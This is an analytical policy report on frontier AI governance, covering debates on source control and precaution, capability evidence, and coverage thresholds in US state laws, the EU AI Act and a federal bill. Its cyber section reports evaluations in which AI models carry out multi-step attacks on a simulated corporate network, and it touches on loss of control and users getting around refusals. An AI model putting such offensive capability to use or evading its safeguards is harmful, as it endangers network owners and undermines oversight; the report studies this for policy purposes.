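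Two further points limit the argument. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that it does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that governments regulate most safety-critical technologies at several stages. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and separate rules cover pilots, maintenance and landing, so governments can regulate both a product and its uses.

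#### The latest version

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They want a broad set of defences, focused on resilience because it is the most neglected.

Narayanan and Kapoor's tone on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, has changed more. In 2025, they said they had barely discussed it because they did not expect it to overcome bottlenecks in the outside world. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. The November essay announces regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results,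 expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

This concession is sensible and important. The case for leaving development free now depends partly on a measurement that somebody has to keep repeating, and developers hold much of the relevant evidence.

### The argument for control at the source

The second argument runs as follows:

1. AI can contribute to mass harm.
2. Governments control technologies of that kind at the source.
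3. AI has a controllable source, namely advanced chips and the large training runs that use them.

It follows that governments should control who gets the chips and what they train.

This reasoning is common in research on AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", adapts President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under the proposal, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

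#### What AI can do in a cyberattack

Most of the evidence for the first premise is about cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

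In April 2026 the institute reported results for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger budget. The model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the larger budget, so part of the improvement came from the budget. This offers little reassurance because a well-funded attacker can also spend more.

No human defenders responded to the attack on the simulated network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network from start to finish, but not that it could do the same to a bank with a competent security team.

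OpenAI provided evidence about harder targets in September 2026, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 edition of the company's safety framework puts a model at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The designation is the company's own judgement, and a developer can gain publicity by announcing that its product is powerful. But it also brought OpenAI costly restrictions and political attention, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

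#### What AI can do for a would-be bioterrorist

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the best study so far, reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

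This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, none of which a chatbot can supply. But those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

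The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill and might benefit more from expert advice. The models it used are now well over a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

AI Frontiers adds that many things make weapons easier to build, including a larger supply of physics PhDs, and nobody regulates degrees as if they were weapons. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a PhD takes years and trains one person, while a company can give millions of people access to a model on the same day.

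The first premise therefore holds for serious cyberattacks, which could plausibly cause billions of dollars in damage. There is no direct proof that it holds for mass death, but that remains a reasonable concern.

#### Do governments control such technologies at the source?

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrate on those materials. Kapoor and Narayanan note that preventing proliferation has also taken decades of diplomacy and, at times, military force.

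They give examples of governments that tried similar controls on information and later retreated. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

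Supporters of source control can answer that neither example involved a potential catastrophe. Bomb instructions help one person kill dozens or hundreds, and encryption conceals crimes rather than causing them. But the examples help explain why the nuclear controls lasted. The harm was enormous, and the material was scarce. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. The second premise is therefore true only where the third is.

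#### Are chips like uranium?

There is a good case that the supply of the most advanced chips has narrower bottlenecks than most industries, at least for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Another company, Nvidia, dominates chip design.

AI Frontiers objects that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable ones. It also argues that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed to train a model, while even improved enrichment methods still require uranium.

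Finally, a finished model is software, and once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the best models and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months". In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Both claims concern general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

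Hatz reports Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord infers that even with the same level of security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

The best reply is that even a temporary delay can be valuable. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Chips also matter after training, because someone who downloads a model's weights still needs computing power to run thousands of copies at once.

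The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose other developers match a dangerous model after four months. If software companies need three months to fix the flaws the model can find, the delay protects their customers. But if hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment, it covers only a sixth of that time. Controls on chips and training runs can therefore supplement resilience but not replace it, and the third premise is true only in this limited form.

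#### What the nuclear comparison is still good for

Hatz concludes that critics of the nuclear analogy often object to an assumption that many of the 43 works do not make, that AI resembles nuclear technology closely enough to copy the treaties. Some of the works use nuclear history as a warning. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead.

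This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to the second argument, which depends on AI having something that works like enriched uranium.

### A growth technology with a hazardous top tier

A third position combines the two. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects AI's typical effects to be governable but thinks its worst outcomes could be as irreversible as nuclear ones. He would rely on standards, audits and liability for most uses, such as coding assistants and customer service. For "extreme applications" he recommends capability thresholds, independent audits, staged release, kill switches and international coordination.

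He also proposes five tests of whether AI is leaving the normal path:

- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform
- whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years

These tests are sensible, but Makrehchi attaches no figures to them, so two people could look at the same year of progress and disagree about whether AI had passed. The second and third tests bear most directly on catastrophic risk, and they are also the ones where outsiders depend most on what companies disclose.

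Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a compromise can be coherent. They see their view and its main rival, which expects superintelligence soon, as different accounts of how technology affects society, and warn that mixing them may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two views do conflict on some policies. Publishing model weights spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could be disastrous if a model is dangerous no matter who uses it. Licensing only a few developers could reduce that risk, but it concentrates the market and creates single points of failure.

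But a government can act on much of this without settling which account is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures they think would help either way, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. In 2026 they placed voluntary testing before release low on their scale of "extraordinary" interventions. The main disagreement is over compulsory restrictions on the most capable models, where the decision depends partly on how capable those models are. Evidence such as AISI's network test can inform that decision without resolving questions about future superintelligence.

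A more practical difficulty is that the top tier is not a separate product. Nuclear power stations usually run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material. But the same AI model may help a programmer fix a software flaw and a thief exploit it. OpenAI dealt with this by giving approved testers of GPT-6 Astra more access than the public, whose version refuses advanced cyber requests. This works only while OpenAI controls the weights and users don't get around the refusals.

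The top tier also changes over time. If open-weight models are only months behind, abilities that justify special controls this year may be freely available next year, and part of the ordinary economy would then carry a hazard once confined to a few companies. This makes the third position harder to apply than it sounds, because it cannot draw a permanent line between low-risk uses and dangerous models. It still fits the evidence best, since many uses of AI are low-risk and a source of growth, while some present models can do serious damage.

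### Comparing the four on the same criteria

Klinke and Renn's eight criteria for sorting risks make the comparison more exact. The ratings below are this report's own judgments, since Klinke and Renn never rated frontier AI. They describe each technology with its present safeguards and leave out pollution from generating electricity.

| Criterion | Electricity | Nuclear reactors | Research on dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
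|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Small per accident | Very large | Possibly millions of deaths | Small in most uses, possibly very large at the top |
| Probability | High for small accidents | Low | Probably low | High for small harms, unknown for disasters |
| Incertitude | Low | Moderate and disputed | High | Very high |
| Ubiquity | Local | Regional | Global | Global |
| Persistency | Short | Decades | Months to decades | Varies, but published weights remain available |
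| Irreversibility | Low, apart from deaths | High near the site | High | Low for most errors, high for published weights |
| Delay | None | Hours to decades | Days to weeks | Minutes to years |
| Mobilisation | Low | High | Moderate to high | High and probably rising |

Electricity's ratings are nearly all low, and its one high rating is for small accidents that engineers and insurers understand well. Frontier AI has two ratings in several rows because the same model can draft an email or attack a network.

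In its dangerous uses, AI looks more like pathogen research than a reactor. A reactor is a large object in a known place, and even a meltdown leaves most of the world untouched. Pathogens and model weights can both be copied, and nobody can reliably recall them once they spread. How dangerous they are also depends heavily on who has them. The main difference is that a laboratory can study a pathogen without offering it to the public, while an AI company makes money by giving as many people as possible access to its model.

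The high uncertainty about AI's risks is a reason not to put all of AI in a single class. Most everyday uses fit Klinke and Renn's normal area. Cyberattacks come closest to the Cyclops class, because experts can roughly estimate the damage from a failed hospital network or power grid but not how often attackers will succeed. Loss of control over an AI system belongs in the Pythia class, because experts can estimate neither the damage nor the probability. Help with biological weapons currently falls somewhere between the two, and a larger trial with current models and some trained biologists among the participants would help considerably in classifying it.

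## How AI laws decide which models count as dangerous

Researchers can place AI in several classes of risk, but a company has to know whether a law applies to its model. Lawmakers therefore set a coverage threshold, a test of computing power, revenue or capability that determines which models or developers the law applies to. They also define how much harm counts as catastrophic, so that developers know which risks to look for.

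Under the American laws, a developer has to publish information about a very large model even if it is harmless, while a smaller model that could help kill thousands of people may be exempt.

### How much harm is enough

California's act has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws set the same minimum harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the model to contribute materially to the harm. The harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 2,000 unconnected frauds costing $1 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

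None of the laws sets a probability at which a risk becomes "material". Two companies could disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is material, and each could act on its own view, at least until a court or regulator objected.

Legislators could easily have chosen other figures. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 set the damage threshold at $500 million, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York later adopted the figure in California's enacted law. The two laws still differ because the New York State Senate's text excludes falls in the value of shares. If a cyberattack costs a company $200 million in repairs and reduces its market value by $3 billion, only the repairs count in New York, and they are well below the threshold. California's act has no such exclusion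 and counts "intangible property", so a court there might have to decide whether the lost market value counts.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without using figures. It is a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

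This definition could cover the 2,000 frauds, as well as slow damage to elections or privacy that never produces a single incident. It is also much vaguer. A developer can at least try to estimate whether an accident would kill 50 people, but there is no agreed measure of harm to society as a whole.

### The thresholds in each law

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Developers with heavier duties |
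|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | The most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to include any above 10²⁵ operations | No size test |
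| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If an advanced chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 chips would need nine or ten months. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million, so whether a developer can reach the threshold depends partly on how much money it has.

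The American laws count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. They don't apply to businesses that only use someone else's model or build an application on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

Many bills contain the same numbers because legislators have mostly copied one another, not because 10²⁶ is a scientific finding. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill, which died in the state senate this year, also used 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The figure of 10²⁶ goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

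Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have no separate threshold for these models. They cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a specialised model for designing viruses would probably be exempt however much computing power its developer used to train it.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

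The bill's text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers. It adds up the figures for a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
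- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

According to the summary from the Office of Lori Trahan, every frontier developer would publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Large developers would also write a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to do all of this and hire an independent verifier licensed by the government.

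The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws set no such standard. This standard gives the verifier a substantive question, but it is very hard to answer because the benefits of a general-purpose model are spread across the economy and nobody knows the probability of the worst outcomes.

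Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the bill, said that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would, but the bill also requires high revenue, so a laboratory that had spent $2 billion of investors' money and sold almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier. That laboratory might have some of the most capable models in the world and no customers to report problems with them.

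These tiers may change. The bill went to two House committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version she had summarized would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

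### How the EU classes AI twice

The EU act sorts AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it.

The act treats a system as "high-risk" in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift or many medical devices, or is itself such a product. The second is when its use is on a list that includes recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring, policing and border control, though the act exempts some listed systems that do only minor preparatory work. The amount of computing power used to train a system does not affect whether it is high-risk.

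The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by whether they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as test results, training data and the number of users.

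Suppose a small company builds recruitment software on a frontier model. The company has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which include good data and human oversight. The model's developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the company replaces the model with a tiny one of its own, its product is still high-risk but no longer uses a model with systemic risk.

Whether AI laws should regulate uses or models is disputed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its rules on how AI systems would be used. That suits recruitment software, which has a definite purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Negotiators later added rules for models, and ChatGPT's sudden success gave them a strong reason to do so.

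Compute thresholds and rules about uses each cover failures that the other would miss. No plausible compute threshold would have covered a small, specialised program such as Epic's sepsis tool, whereas rules about uses could have required testing it in hospitals. But rules about lawful uses offer little protection against a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, because he will not register as the operator of a high-risk system.

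Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a law can contain both kinds of rule without either being worthwhile. The European example shows only that governments don't have to choose between them. The European law also leaves a gap, because its rules for models generally start to apply when a company puts a model on the European market. A model that a company uses only internally may be exempt, whereas California requires large developers to assess internal use.

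### What a threshold should measure

California has to review its definitions every year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the reviewers must consider. A developer should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. A good threshold should also pick out the models that are actually dangerous, and the four main candidates differ most on this point.

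#### Computing power

A developer decides how many chips to use and for how long, so it can estimate the total computing power before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. California's definition includes developers who intend to use enough computing power, so the law can apply from the start of training.

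More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models, but the relationship is loose, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it look looser. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. OpenAI had apparently got better results from less computing power by giving a smaller model a great deal of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought the computing power used in training would probably rise again with GPT-6. OpenAI had not published the figures, so outsiders could not look up whether either model exceeded a legal threshold.

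The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has published figures showing that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which added a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning to V3 and, in the company's own tests, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming.

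In 2024, researchers including several from Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. Their range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts the wait at about 17 to 47 months. They measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how well a model can do something dangerous, such as hack a bank.

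A threshold based on training also ignores the computing power used to run the model. Claude Opus 4.6 got further in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack when it had a larger token budget, so training figures can understate what a well-funded customer could do with a model.

As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 in 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient new models while covering large, unremarkable ones.

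Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that governments should use computing power as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what precautions those models need. The California act partly follows this approach. It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify models, and large developers must then set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test for those capabilities. This is a good defence of compute thresholds as long as the filter catches the dangerous models, but the law requires nobody to test a model that falls below the threshold.

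#### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is easy to check, especially for companies with audited accounts, and a company usually knows last year's figure before it starts a new training run. Revenue also shows whether a developer can afford lawyers and safety staff. But it is almost useless for judging how dangerous a model is, since a company could earn $500 million from office software or advertisements.

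Research spending is more closely tied to a model's capabilities, because developers spend money on chips, data and staff to make their models more capable. It is harder for outsiders to check in a private company. The FRONTIER Act counts spending regardless of how a company treats it for accounting or tax purposes, which removes one way to hide it. Like computing power, spending can understate a model's capabilities, because a developer with better methods can get the same result for less money.

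Money is therefore a better basis for deciding how much work to require from a developer than for deciding whether its model is dangerous. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered only models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law dropped the cost test.

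#### Measured capability

Measured capability is the only one of these thresholds that tests for danger directly. How much a developer spent hardly matters if its model can take over a corporate network without help. Saxena writes that the FRONTIER Act would set obligations "according to what a system can do", but coverage under the July text depends on computing power and money.

Legislators have good reasons to hesitate before classifying models by their test results. Developers can run the tests only once they have a model to test, which is too late for rules about training. The results also depend on the testers' budget, tools and skill, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation could test half-heartedly. And a law that names a particular test may be out of date within a year, once every new model passes it.

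### A smaller model that can do more

A hypothetical company has 80 employees and no affiliates, and its revenue last year was $30 million. It has spent $600 million on AI over three years, mostly on a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. It now trains a new model from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Because of improved data and methods, the new model is much better than the old one at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offers it to customers in the United States and Europe.

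The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover the new model because it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company is still a "frontier developer" because of its old model, but the duty to publish information applies only to frontier models. California's act, in the copy kept by AGORA, and the Illinois bill, in the text from the state's General Assembly, only encourage developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models.

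The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover the new model either. Even the government's proposed power to suspend a model in an emergency would apply only above 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's act does cover it, since 4 × 10²⁵ operations is four times its threshold. The company has to notify the Commission regardless of its size. If the company had needed only 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model if it found out how capable the model was. If a customer used the model to rank job applicants, that product would be on the EU's high-risk list in either case.

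Coverage also depends on how the company built the model. If it had continued training its old model, the American laws would count both stages, 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and would cover the resulting model. The company would still have only the lightest duties, because its revenue and spending are too low for a higher tier.

A company might fine-tune a large model that another company has published. The state laws count the original training run when they define a frontier model, but California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. The company doing the fine-tuning would probably be exempt, though a court could disagree.

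A developer might also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. New York removed that rule when it adopted California's definitions.

The exemption applies to companies of any size. A company with $100 billion in revenue could release the same model, and the state laws would not cover it, because a large developer's duties also apply only to its frontier models. This is a practical concern because Epoch AI's comparison involving GPT-5 shows that even the best-funded developers sometimes use less computing power for a better model, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5 is below 10²⁶.

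### Who can move the threshold

California's legislators wrote into the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, but the act he signed a year later kept the 10²⁶ threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions. In New York, the office that administers the law can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028.

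The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation, which is faster than amending the law, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, and aim to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. If the official found that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could now help someone build a weapon, they could not lower the threshold to include it. The restriction protects small companies from a regulator who wants to cover more developers, but it assumes that the training runs that produce dangerous models will only get larger.

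The Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can designate individual models, so a developer below 10²⁵ operations can't be certain before training that it will stay outside the rules for systemic risk. American legislators could limit that uncertainty by keeping 10²⁶ as the automatic threshold and letting an agency add a smaller model only after tests had shown a specific dangerous ability. The 80-person company would then have no extra duties while it trained its new model, but would have them once tests showed that the model had such an ability.

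## Whether caution or permission should be the default

When a law covers a model whose dangers are still unknown, the government can hold the model back until the developer shows that it is safe, or allow it until a critic shows that it is harmful. Good evidence about a new technology is scarce at first, so the side that has to supply it will often lose.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely. A weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this weak form sensible. For example,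 a regulator may have good reason to limit exposure to a suspected carcinogen even if nobody can prove that low doses cause harm.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) quotes a strong form of the principle, under which activities "should not proceed" when their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". This form makes the innovator prove safety, whereas the weak form only removes an excuse for doing nothing. Nobody fully understands the effects of any new technology, so a government that took the strong form literally would block nearly all of them. Sunstein's main objection is that the government would also have to block its own precautions. For example, a ban on a new medicine leaves patients with the disease, and nobody fully understands the effects of the ban either.

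In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower version of the principle, which calls for precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underrate the expected damage from a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the disaster.

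Sunstein (2006) recommends in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators buy an "option" when they don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. They would pay to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, much as a buyer might pay a deposit to hold a house while a surveyor inspects it.

### Permission by default

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) defends "permissionless innovation" rather than caution as the default, meaning that people may generally try out new technologies and business models without asking first. If something goes wrong, the courts, product recalls and consumer protection law deal with it.

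Thierer mainly argues that companies discover faults by using their products, so a rule that prevents use also prevents them from finding the faults. He also argues that rules written in advance can miss harms nobody foresaw and tend to outlive their usefulness. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the government had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations.

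Thierer makes an exception for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He includes autonomous weapons among his examples and accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technologies. His position is therefore closer to Sunstein's than their labels suggest, and they differ more about proof. Thierer wants critics of an AI system to prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis. Critics can do this for a common harm, but the data needed to show that a one-off disaster is likely might come only from the disaster itself.

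Thierer wrote in May 2022, before ChatGPT, that the vast majority of AI technologies were nothing like a ticking bomb. That is still plausible, and the laws of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about the few models that might be exceptions.

### When to act on the worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions for putting the worst case first. Sunstein retells Gardiner's example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone might choose A if they knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but they would be wise to choose B if they had no idea of the chance.

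Choosing B follows the "maximin" rule, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and picking the least bad. Gardiner took three conditions for using this rule from the philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to an outcome that people can hardly accept.
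- The threat is realistic.

Applied to frontier AI, the case for precaution has three premises:

1. Frontier AI could realistically cause a disaster that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that disaster.
3. Society can tolerate the cost of waiting.

It follows that governments should restrain the most capable models before anyone has proved them dangerous.

The harm in the first premise could certainly be irreversible, but it is harder to say whether it is realistic. The best evidence of danger is about cyberattacks, and a society would recover from most of those. Gardiner's third condition requires something worse, such as a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, for which the evidence is much weaker. He excludes far-fetched threats but gives no obvious way to identify them, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about which threats are far-fetched.

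The second premise is largely true of loss of control. But regulators often know something about a risk even when they cannot put one number on it, and then they may not need maximin. Sunstein describes a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which makes it worth adopting wherever in that range the true figure lies. Suppose that a testing rule for AI costs $100 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure whether it would, but people can argue about that more usefully than about the exact probability of disaster.

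The third premise is the weakest. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that the potential harms of very powerful AI are greater than the potential benefits, because such AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research if democracies stopped. Maximin no longer favours caution if caution could also end in catastrophe.

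But the losses from waiting depend on what is delayed. Banning frontier development for decades would sacrifice a great deal, so it fails Gardiner's second condition. Delaying one new model for three months of tests sacrifices very little, because customers can keep using the old ones. His conditions therefore support delaying particular releases much better than they support stopping AI. Even a short delay has to produce something, such as test results or repaired software, or it only postpones the same risk.

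Philosophers also dispute whether caution can be a single rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, one of several critiques, extends earlier proofs that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, and argues that the conflict remains when probabilities are unknown. But a government can be cautious without adopting maximin. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two grounds for caution. Some people dislike unknown probabilities and assume the unfavourable ones, while others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. Better evidence could persuade the first group to relax, but the second might still want strict rules for a risk that everyone agrees is small.

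### Safety from trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky denies that waiting is the safe choice. The book's opening, as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, contrasts "trial and error" with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. Wildavsky argues that society is usually better off with resilience, by which he means learning from errors and recovering in better shape.

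Precaution can also replace a known danger with an unknown one. Contemporary Thinkers, a reference site, summarises his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If the government bans it, manufacturers may switch to a substitute that scientists know far less about. Similarly, strict rules on well-tested commercial AI models could push users towards downloadable models with fewer safeguards.

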